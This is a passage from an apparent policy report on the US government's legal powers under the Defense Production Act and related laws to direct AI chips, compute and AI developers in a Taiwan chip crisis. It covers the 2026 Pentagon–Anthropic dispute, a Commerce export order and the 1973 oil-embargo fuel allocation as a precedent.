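4. If cabinet secretaries disagree about whose program comes first and can't settle it, the president decides.

Trump changed the 2012 order on September 8, 2026, but only for energy. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) lets the interior and energy secretaries each use the powers over energy and sends their disputes to the National Energy Dominance Council. Commerce keeps its authority over chips, but an order giving a data center priority for electricity would come from the Interior or Energy Department.

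Which companies the order could reach depends mostly on where they are.

| Target | Within reach? | Practical limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's stock in the United States | Yes | Nvidia may have sold much of it already |
| TSMC's factories in Arizona | Yes | AI chips made there still need packaging in Taiwan |
| American cloud providers | Probably | Little precedent for rented compute |
| Chips that Nvidia buys from Taiwan | Through Nvidia | The chips have to leave the island |
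| TSMC's factories in Taiwan | No | Taiwan's government decides |
| South Korean memory makers | No | Washington can ask but not order |

The chips Nvidia has in stock would be the easiest to redirect. A directive could require the company to ship them to a government laboratory instead of a social media firm. The firm could not collect damages from Nvidia, because the act protects a company from liability for anything that results from obeying an order.

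A directive could require TSMC's American subsidiary to make AI processors in Arizona instead of Apple's phone chips. This would be slow to help, because a wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced factory and would then still need a packaging line. Intel can package chips in the United States, but a processor designed for TSMC's packaging method would have to be adapted first.

No American order binds a factory in Taiwan. Washington's influence would come through TSMC's customers, since Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Broadcom are American. If a mild quarantine let half the chips through, the Commerce Department could allocate much of TSMC's advanced output by telling the American buyers where to send it, but in a complete cutoff there would be nothing to send. For memory chips, the Pentagon has had a non-binding arrangement with South Korea since 2023 under which each country asks its companies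 to prioritize the other's defense orders. It does not cover an AI developer's commercial purchases.

As a milder first step, a president could designate AI chips as scarce under section 102. Nobody could then accumulate chips beyond the "reasonable demands of business", or buy them to resell above market prices, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*. Trump designated medical supplies this way in March 2020. A designation would suit the early weeks of a quarantine, when hoarding is most likely. But developers whose compute has been more than doubling each year could claim that almost any purchase was reasonable.

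The criminal penalties are weak. Breaking a Title I order can bring up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, which is less than the price of one leading AI processor. Large companies would probably obey anyway, because they depend on the government for contracts and export licenses.

### Rented compute, access to a model and changes to a model

Congress wrote Title I for goods, which include chips. The law's reach is less certain once the chips are running in a data center.

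There is a fairly strong case that Title I covers rented compute. It applies to materials, services and facilities, and a cloud company sells a service from a facility. Commerce's definition of a set-aside also includes reserving "facilities capacity". Commerce could tell Amazon to hold back a tenth of its AI chips for rated orders, much as it could tell a steel mill to hold back a tenth of its output.

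A developer that uses its chips only for its own models has a better argument for refusing a rated order. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a rated order for something it provides only for its own use, if it has filled no outside orders for it in two years. xAI could hardly claim this exemption while renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The exemption also applies to rated orders, so Commerce could try an allocation directive instead.

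Developers already sell access to their models, so an agency could place a rated order for it as it would for any other service. The dispute would be over conditions. Under the same rules, a supplier may refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and a developer could say that its ban on certain military uses is one of those terms. The government could answer that the phrase covers matters such as price and delivery, and that Commerce can direct the company to accept the order. A demand for a copy of the model, to run on government computers, would be harder to defend if the developer had never sold one.

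The government would have its weakest case if it ordered a developer to change a model, for example by retraining it without some of its safeguards. The rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, and a model without those safeguards may not exist until the developer makes it. The developer could also argue that training a model to respond in a particular way is speech, which the First Amendment stops the government from compelling.

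The government could reply that Section 101 lets a president require anyone "capable" of filling an order to accept it. In March 2020, Trump used the act to order General Motors, a carmaker, to produce ventilators. General Motors was already preparing to make them, so no court had to decide whether it could have refused. The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the act on Anthropic raised the same question for AI.

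A chip shortage would strengthen some of these claims more than others. It would give the government a reason to reserve compute, and perhaps to make a developer postpone a training run so that the chips can be used for something else. But it would give little reason to change a model's safeguards, so an official who wanted to do that during a quarantine would need another justification.

### A law that keeps expiring

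Most of the act has an expiry date. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, for periods ranging from a few months to six years, but it has allowed at least two lapses in the past four decades, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Since the second lapse it has lived on short extensions:

- In November 2025 Congress revived the act until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).
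- In December 2025 the annual defense law moved the date to September 30, 2026.
- In September 2026 a stopgap spending law moved it to December 11, 2026.

The evidence for the last date is good but indirect. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated August 2, replaces September 30 with December 11 in the act's expiry clause. Trump signed the stopgap law on September 2. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) says that the law funds the government through December 11 and extends "a broad range of programs", but does not name the DPA. The administration used the act for fuel in late October, which is further evidence that it did not expire in September.

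December 11 is less than a week away, and another short extension is the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds expects a new stopgap to run until February or March, and the administration has reportedly suggested March 31 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Unless Congress extends the DPA in that bill or another, the act will lapse for a third time.

Haynes Boone explains that during the 2025 lapse, companies still had to fill the rated orders they already held and were still protected from liability. Agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an existing one, although they could arguably keep ordering under contracts rated before the deadline. If a quarantine began during a lapse, missile suppliers would therefore still have rated orders to fill, but Commerce could not use the act to start allocating AI chips.

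Four provisions of the act never expire: the ban on using it to control wages or prices without a vote of Congress, the protection from liability, the rules for voluntary agreements, and the government's power to review foreign investments. During a lapse, Washington could still bring Nvidia and the AI developers together at step 3, but it could not give them orders under Title I.

Older laws partly cover a lapse in the Act. When it lapsed in 1990–91, during the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush relied on other statutes in January 1991 to keep priority orders going for the armed forces. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) still cites those statutes and Bush's order as part of the legal basis for the priority system. Under these statutes, the government can put a military purchase first, but Commerce cannot divide chips among civilian users.

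### Would a president have to declare an emergency?

A president can currently use Title I without declaring an emergency. BIS's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), the rule that set Commerce's current allocation procedures, covers "emergency and non-emergency conditions." In a quarantine, officials could therefore start reserving chips while still calling the Chinese operation a customs dispute.

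H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the act until 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would also restrict the president's use of Title I to addressing a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April.

The bill's wording may be narrower. The version introduced in February, the House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), adds the emergency condition to the subsection on civilian distribution, next to the two findings. On that reading, the Pentagon could still place rated orders in a quarantine without a declaration, and only the division of chips among civilians would need one. The bill also limits control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days, and raises the maximum fine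 to $100,000.

A president can easily declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation, and no statute defines the term. The difficulty would be political. In the first week of a quarantine, the administration may want to avoid calling the inspections a crisis, because the word could frighten shipping companies and insurers away from Taiwan and invite China to escalate. If the president has to declare an emergency before Commerce can allocate chips, the allocation will probably come later, perhaps after hoarding has begun, and would be harder to end quietly if China started sending its ships home.

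A president might get around this by claiming that a chip order addresses an emergency already declared. Trump linked the energy decisions of April 2026 to an emergency proclaimed in January 2025, and dozens of other declared emergencies remain in force, some of them about China and advanced technology. A company that lost its chips would have reason to challenge such a claim in court.

It is unclear whether the bill will become law. It had no Senate version by mid-August, but in June its sponsor, Representative Davidson of Ohio, proposed attaching it to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

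Congress is also debating presidents' use of the act on unwilling parties. The Congressional Record's index for March 2026 lists, under "Defense Production Act," a debate over an Energy Department order to restart oil production at a pipeline in California. Because the pipeline's owner, Sable Offshore, wanted to restart it and the main opposition came from the state, an order that an AI developer resisted would be a harder test of the act.

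### Seizure, and the other emergency laws

The DPA does not allow the government to take over a company. The original act had a title on requisitioning property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953.

A president who tried to seize an AI developer without authority from a statute would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War and with a steel strike hours away, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The government argued that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in Korea. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 that June. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power has to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and found that neither allowed the seizure.

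Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. The president's power would be greatest for rated orders for chips, which Congress has authorized. It would probably be weakest for a takeover of OpenAI, because Congress once granted a power to requisition property under this act and then let it expire. The government would also have a weaker justification than Truman had, since the United States would not be at war.

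Two older statutes do allow seizure. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, a president can place a compulsory order for supplies that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill it. The second statute gives similar powers in wartime or when war is imminent. These are the clearest legal routes to step 5. But the 1948 law covers "articles or materials" from a plant, mine or other facility, and a developer would dispute that a model is an article.

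The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 would also let the government block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest, once a president has declared an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. In a quarantine, a president could forbid American companies from applying for a Chinese permit to export chips from Taiwan. The government could also stop some foreign customers from renting American data centers. That would free compute for others, but the government would need a different law to decide who got it.

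The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs, even though it lets a president "regulate" imports. A court that read the DPA the same way would probably uphold an order for Nvidia to ship its chips to the Pentagon first, but reject an order for a developer to retrain its model.

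## How Washington pressed AI companies in 2026 without a Taiwan crisis

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic remove safeguards from its Claude models. Chips were leaving Taiwan as usual, and the war with Iran had not yet begun. Officials did not carry out the threat, but over the rest of the year they labeled Anthropic a security risk, cut off foreigners' access to two of its models, and reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to stop a line of research.

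### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a contract with the Defense Department in 2024 and renewed it in 2025. According to *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic* (Gates, 2026), the company ruled out two uses of Claude: fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days, which would have removed both exceptions.

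Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24, and gave the company until Friday to agree. Officials said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could declare it a supply chain risk, or invoke the DPA and use the software without its consent, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Amodei refused on Thursday.

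The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the military does. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth said soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The worry behind the rhetoric is serious, because a commander who relies on a model can't easily plan around its maker's view of which operations are acceptable.

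Amodei was concerned that some lawful uses might still be dangerous, including fully autonomous armed drones and AI-assisted surveillance that could track dissent. Anthropic said no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on either use. It had already accepted a great deal of military work, so the dispute covered a small part of what the Pentagon might want from Claude.

### Two threats at odds with each other

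According to Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), the DPA threat could have meant either forcing Anthropic to adapt its model without the built-in safety limits or removing the restrictions from the contract without changing the model.

Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that no government had used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. Dodge expected the government to lose in court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more cautious, saying that the government might try to overrule a company's objections and that a lawsuit was realistic if neither side gave way.

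Critics also noticed that the two threats were inconsistent. A supply chain risk is something the military should keep out of its systems, whereas a DPA order implies that the military can't do without the product. The Pentagon could have answered that it needed to compel Anthropic because Claude was valuable and the company unreliable, but compulsion would not have made the company more reliable. If officials feared that Anthropic might quietly change the model, forcing it to work for them would have given them more reason to worry.

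Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected on other grounds, warning that using the DPA against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Congress has to keep renewing the DPA, so using it on an unwilling AI developer in a contract dispute might leave a president with a weaker law, or none, in a later chip shortage.

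### The label and OpenAI's contract

When the deadline passed on February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Washington normally reserves the label for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic said no American company had ever received it. Hegseth gave the company up to six months to hand its work over to another provider. War with Iran began the next day. The Pentagon was reportedly still using Claude in that war some days later, Gates writes. Anthropic had not withdrawn it, so a DPA order would have gained the government nothing in the short run.

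Hegseth also declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Tess Bridgeman, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, argued that the law gave him no such power, because the procurement statute he was probably using covers only certain sensitive information systems. According to Amodei, the formal notice Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower, applying to Claude only where a customer used it directly in Pentagon contracts.

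The difference between the two versions mattered for Anthropic's computing power because Claude runs in data centers owned by Amazon and Google, which are both military contractors. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, wrote that a full ban would be the "commercial equivalent of the death penalty", because every commercial cloud company that could take Anthropic as a customer also works for the Pentagon. The narrow version did no comparable damage. Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion at the time of the dispute, and Fortune (2026) reported that investors had valued it at $965 billion by June.

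OpenAI took the work, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said within hours of Hegseth's announcement that the company would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected both principles "in law and policy". On paper, these terms are close to what Anthropic had asked for. The difference may be that OpenAI's limits follow existing law, which the government interprets and can change, while Anthropic wanted its own limits. Many of OpenAI's customers disliked the deal. At least 1.5 million people stopped using ChatGPT, according to Gates, and Altman spent the following weekend defending and revising the deal.

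### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. In late August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that one supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing the government and had no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

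On September 25, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the military considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

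The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defense work. In March, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal within 180 days, or by early September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The California ruling also remained in effect, and Anthropic said after the appeals ruling that it was considering further review.

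Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a supply chain risk, which suggests hidden sabotage more than a published list of forbidden uses. But the majority's reading governs for now. The technology trade group CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading widens what the label can cover and leaves contractors uncertain. A developer that openly refuses a military use must now assume it could lawfully lose its defense business.

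### The export order of June

The Pentagon dispute ended without a binding order on how Anthropic ran its business, but the Commerce Department issued one. On June 12 it told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone.

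An American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and called the order "a misunderstanding". The government had not made the order public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026).

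Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new models before release. The order stated that it did not authorize "any mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as Eastern Mirror reported. Commerce got around that limit by using export law. On June 26 it exempted "certain trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it could now supply the model to a set of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the export order lasted 18 days.

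Mayer Brown doubts the order's legal basis. Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. In three published opinions, the last in 2014, it had said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but Anthropic had complied the same evening the order was issued, long before any court could rule.

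### An accord, a task force and a request

In the fall the government went back to asking companies to cooperate. On September 29 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

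Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force would coordinate federal AI efforts and reach out to AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious groups, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump did not say what powers the force would have.

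Creating a task force does not by itself add to the government's legal powers. In a chip shortage, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon would still hold the power to issue DPA orders, unless Trump reassigned it, as he did for energy in September. Clayton could still matter a good deal by coordinating the agencies and giving companies one person to call. His job also includes overseeing the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and electronic intelligence service.

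By then the NSA was worried about encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind it, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

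VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. The NSA has since disputed the reports and says it is not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency could maintain this even if it did ask for a pause, because code-breaking is a small part of what these companies work on.

In a joint statement on December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said researchers at each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the government. The companies said they had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research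 won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. By citing it, they seem to have politely refused at least part of the request.

In a statement the same day, Clayton called cooperation "essential" and reminded the companies of their promises in the accord, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The quoted remarks mention no legal power to stop the research.

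### What the government gained by asking

On the five-step scale of government control, Washington's actions toward AI developers in 2026 range from a threat to a binding order.

| When | Action | What it required of the company | Nearest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | DPA threat | Nothing, because no order followed | 1 |
| March | Supply chain risk label | Nothing, but refusal cost it Pentagon business | 2 |
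| June | Export order on Fable and Mythos | A license for any foreign access | 4 |
| September | White House Accord | Voluntary safety commitments | 3 |
| Weeks before December | Reported request on cryptography | Voluntary limits on research | 3 |

The June order belongs at step 4 because it was binding and determined whom a developer could serve, and the exemption two weeks later let officials choose the first recipients. It is an awkward fit, since the models were not scarce and the government was restricting their supply rather than claiming it. The United States has therefore already given an AI developer an order that counts as emergency direction on this scale, without a shortage or a crisis over Taiwan.

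Elsewhere officials preferred pressure, which has clear advantages for them. A request needs no formal findings, leaves no order for a judge to review, and can stay secret, as the cryptography request reportedly did for weeks. Officials can also drop a request without admitting a mistake. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the June executive order "AI Governance by Phone Call".

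Companies also know what could happen if they refuse. In June they saw Commerce take a leading product offline in one evening, and in September they learned that the supply chain label could survive a court challenge. On June 26, the day of the Mythos exemption, another developer said it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had given officials the partners' names. The company called this a short-term step toward a wider release, and it may have agreed partly to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received.

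The pressure may go further than the public record shows. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or the legal basis, so it is unclear whether officials ordered the changes or companies made them on request. If the report is right, the voluntary arrangement of June already works somewhat like a license.

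Informal pressure has limits, though. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and kept growing. In their December statement, the two companies defended the research that the NSA reportedly wanted to pause. Requests work best when companies give up little by agreeing, and the companies readily agreed to keep their findings secret, which they had their own reasons to do.

### Would a chip shortage change the method?

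None of the 2026 disputes was about who gets computing power. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because it had a substitute within hours, and OpenAI gained from the dispute. If a blockade or quarantine cut off Taiwan's chips, the Pentagon could switch models just as easily, but no chipmaker could replace the missing chips.

This might not matter much for the military's own needs, because they would probably take up only a small part of American compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have strong commercial reasons to find that much for an important customer, so the military might only need to ask.

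A large transfer would be different. If officials asked Nvidia to send a government laboratory chips it had promised to Meta, Nvidia might be willing, but Meta could sue it for breach of contract, and a request would not give Nvidia the liability protection of a DPA order. Companies willing to cooperate might therefore ask for an order, the reverse of what happened in February. Officials would also have a stronger legal case than they did over Anthropic's safeguards.

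The companies that lost chips would resist more than anyone resisted over cryptography. Each could say, probably truthfully, that its work was important to the national lead in AI. The government might persuade them to share lists of their chips, or even to postpone some training runs, but five rivals are unlikely to agree voluntarily on which of them should stop growing.

Washington could also shift computing power without the DPA. If Commerce again required licenses for foreign access to American models, developers would have fewer users to serve and more chips free for other work. The June order suggests that Commerce could do this in a day, though it would face the same legal objections. The supply chain label could also free chips. A version as broad as Hegseth's first announcement would push a developer out of the big clouds, and in a shortage its rivals would quickly rent the chips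 it left behind. On Bridgeman's reading, the law forbids a ban that broad, and the September ruling did not approve one. But a company might have to give up its data centers before a court could stop the government.

The June episode also bears on how officials might handle an ambiguous quarantine. They acted against Anthropic on a warning that the company disputed, then reversed themselves within three weeks, so a government does not always wait for certainty. Acting was easier because the order demanded little of the government and could be withdrawn easily. An order stopping foreign access to American models during a week of Chinese inspections would be about as easy to reverse. Moving chips from one company to another would be harder to reverse, and officials would probably want to know first whether the quarantine was about to end.

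## The oil embargo of 1973 and government rationing of fuel

None of Washington's disputes with AI companies in 2026 arose from a shortage. The 1973 oil embargo is the best precedent for the government allocating scarce supplies in an emergency without being at war with the supplier. Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States that October because it was sending weapons to Israel, which was fighting Egypt and Syria. By January 1974, federal rules determined how refiners and fuel wholesalers shared the available oil. Allocation of this kind is step 4 on the scale of government control.

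### Five months without Arab oil

On October 17, eleven days into the war, Arab oil ministers cut exports by 5% and recommended an embargo against Israel's allies, according to the Center for Israel Education's *October 17, 1973*. Libya stopped its exports to the United States two days later, and the other Arab exporters followed the next day. They lifted the embargo on March 18, 1974, according to the Center for Israel Education's *OPEC Lifts Oil Embargo Against U.S*. Israel had agreed by mid-January to withdraw troops from parts of the Sinai, and the promise of a negotiated settlement with Syria was enough to persuade the producers to end the embargo, according to a U.S. State Department history.

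The ban on sales to the United States probably mattered less than the cut in total output, because oil companies could reroute cargoes from elsewhere. Resources' *Forty Years Later* calls the ban "largely symbolic". In a 2011 history of oil shocks, the economist James Hamilton estimates that Arab members of the oil exporters' group OPEC produced 4.4 million barrels a day less in November than in September. The drop equaled 7.5% of world output, and other countries replaced only a small part of it.

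Hamilton notes economist Lutz Kilian's objection that Saudi and Kuwaiti output had been unusually high in September and would have fallen somewhat anyway. Resources' *Reflections on the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago* goes much further, saying that Saudi output stayed essentially unchanged during the war and for some time afterward. This is hard to reconcile with trade figures from the time, which show Saudi output falling from 8.3 million barrels a day in September to 5.2 million in early November. Hamilton's 7.5% may be a little high, but producers did cut output. The price of a barrel rose from $2.90 before the embargo to $11.65 in January 1974, according to Scholastic Upfront.

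Americans at first expected little trouble, since Middle Eastern oil had met only about 2.5% of the country's consumption in 1972. By November 13, the congressional researcher David Lindahl was far more worried. In *The Arab Oil Embargo and Its Impact on Winter Fuel Shortages*, Lindahl (1973) pointed out that direct imports had more than doubled since 1972 and that refineries in Europe and the Caribbean also used Arab crude to make fuel for the United States. He thought the most likely result was a winter fuel oil shortage of about 25%, with a total shortfall of 35% in the worst case. The country had no strategic reserve. The embargo's real effects had not yet arrived, because tankers that had sailed before it were still at sea.

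Congress approved the allocation law that same week, so it was acting partly on a forecast, as a president would have to in the early weeks of a chip cutoff.

### A bill that was already half passed

Fuel was already short when the embargo began. President Nixon had imposed price controls in 1971, and by the spring of 1973 many gasoline stations had trouble buying fuel. More than 1,000 had closed, according to a government survey. About six months before the embargo, Congress authorized the president to allocate petroleum but did not require it, according to *After the EPAA*, a legal history of the controls (O'Donnell and Glassman 1981). Heating oil and propane were under mandatory allocation before the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act (EPAA) passed.

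A broader bill was also moving through Congress. The Senate passed it 85–10 on June 5, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 162*. According to Voteview, the House passed its own version 337–72 on October 17, the day the Arab ministers announced their cuts. After Congress reconciled the two versions, the House approved the final text 348–46 on November 13, and the Senate approved it 83–3 the next day. The embargo evidently won over some opponents, but the bill had large majorities without it.

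Nixon signed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act on November 27, only 41 days after the first Arab oil cuts, as he had promised in an address two days earlier (Nixon 1973). The comprehensive rules followed on January 15, about two months before the embargo ended.

The Pentagon had moved sooner because it already had a law to use. After losing 300,000 barrels a day, nearly half its supply, it invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA) in mid-November to get fuel ahead of civilian users, according to a report from the time in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Nixon had asked for authority to ration gasoline, and the U.S. Senate had passed the *Energy Emergency Act* by late November. The conference report on that bill proposed a new agency and rationing powers, but the bill never became law.

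O'Donnell and Glassman doubt that the DPA alone could have authorized all of the fuel rationing in 1973. They read the act's limit on controlling civilian distribution to mean that military demand must have caused the scarcity. On that reading, a president could not use the act to divide chips among civilian companies after a Taiwan cutoff, and would need a new law, as in 1973. The argument is weaker today because Congress has since widened the act's definition of national defense, and because Trump made the required findings for medical supplies in 2020, when a pandemic had caused the shortage.

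Other governments also issued orders within weeks, mostly to people who used fuel. The Netherlands and Belgium banned Sunday driving, and West Germany passed a law allowing restrictions on oil use. Britain, France and Denmark had already rationed fuel after the Suez crisis of 1956 cut world oil output by 10%, even though Denmark had taken no part in the fighting.

### How the law divided the oil

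The act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-159* (1973), left the president little choice about whether to intervene. It required him to issue a regulation within 15 days setting the amounts and prices of crude oil, gasoline, heating oil and most other fuels. The Senate's bill as first introduced would have let the president decide when a shortage was bad enough to intervene.

The government based fuel shares on past purchases. As far as practicable, each independent fuel seller and each small or independent refiner was to get at least as much as in the same period of 1972. If the national supply had fallen below its 1972 level, everyone took the same percentage cut. For example, if supply was down 10% in February 1974, a wholesaler that bought 1,000 barrels of gasoline in February 1972 would get 900. The rules of January 1974 also generally required suppliers to keep serving their 1972 customers.

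Congress favored independent companies because it feared that the big oil companies, which owned wells, refineries and stations, would keep scarce fuel for themselves. The act's aims also included protecting home heating, national defense, public services and farming. Two other aims, "economic efficiency" and as little interference with the market as possible, conflicted with the rest. Congress knew this and left the president to balance the aims.

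Price controls were meant to stop a company that had been ordered to sell to an unwanted customer from evading the order by charging more than the customer could pay. The law did let retailers pass on their higher costs dollar for dollar.

Other provisions of the act would also be useful in a chip shortage. A supplier that missed a delivery solely because it was obeying the rules had a defense if the customer sued. Rival companies could meet to coordinate when compliance required it, but only under a government order, with a Justice Department lawyer present and a verbatim transcript. The act also called for oil produced or refined in the United States to stay there, as far as practicable and necessary.

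Nixon set up the Federal Energy Office under William Simon on December 4 to run the program, according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. The Federal Energy Administration took over in 1974, and the Department of Energy later replaced it. These agencies allocated fuel to companies. Drivers waited in line but never needed ration coupons.

### Why the lines got longer

Hamilton cites Frech and Lee's estimate that time in line added 12% to what city residents paid for gasoline in December 1973, before the allocation rules came out, and 50% in March 1974, two months after. In rural areas, the increase went from 24% to 84% over the same period.

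That doesn't prove that allocation made things worse, since the loss of Arab oil was also taking effect over the winter. Price controls explain the lines better. When the legal price is too low to balance supply and demand, drivers have to wait in line for fuel. According to *Reflections on the Oil Shock*, the controls also discouraged American producers from pumping more oil, because they couldn't sell new crude at the price of imported oil.

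Events in 1990 support this view. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait removed nearly 9% of world oil production, more than the 1973 cuts, and the price of crude doubled within a few months. No gasoline lines formed in the United States, which no longer had price controls. The shortage was shorter than in 1973 because Saudi Arabia replaced the missing oil by November, but the 1973 lines had formed within weeks.

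Allocation caused its own problems in 1979, when the Iranian revolution cut supplies again. The rules required suppliers to distribute fuel according to each region's needs before the shortage, even where those needs had changed. In 1980 the Department of Energy declined to bring back controls on heating oil and diesel, saying that such controls "do nothing to increase supplies or to reduce demand". The energy lawyers O'Donnell and Glassman thought most commentators had come to agree.

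The case for the law in 1973 was mainly about who would go without fuel. Congress expected the shortage to close factories, reduce crop planting and disrupt public services, and it did not trust the oil companies to prevent this. Defenders of the program later argued that, despite its faults, it got the country through the winter without mass unemployment or widespread loss of home heating. This is a fair defense of giving priority to hospitals and farms, but a much weaker one of holding down the price for everyone, and it cannot justify keeping the controls after the embargo ended.

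### Seven years of emergency rules

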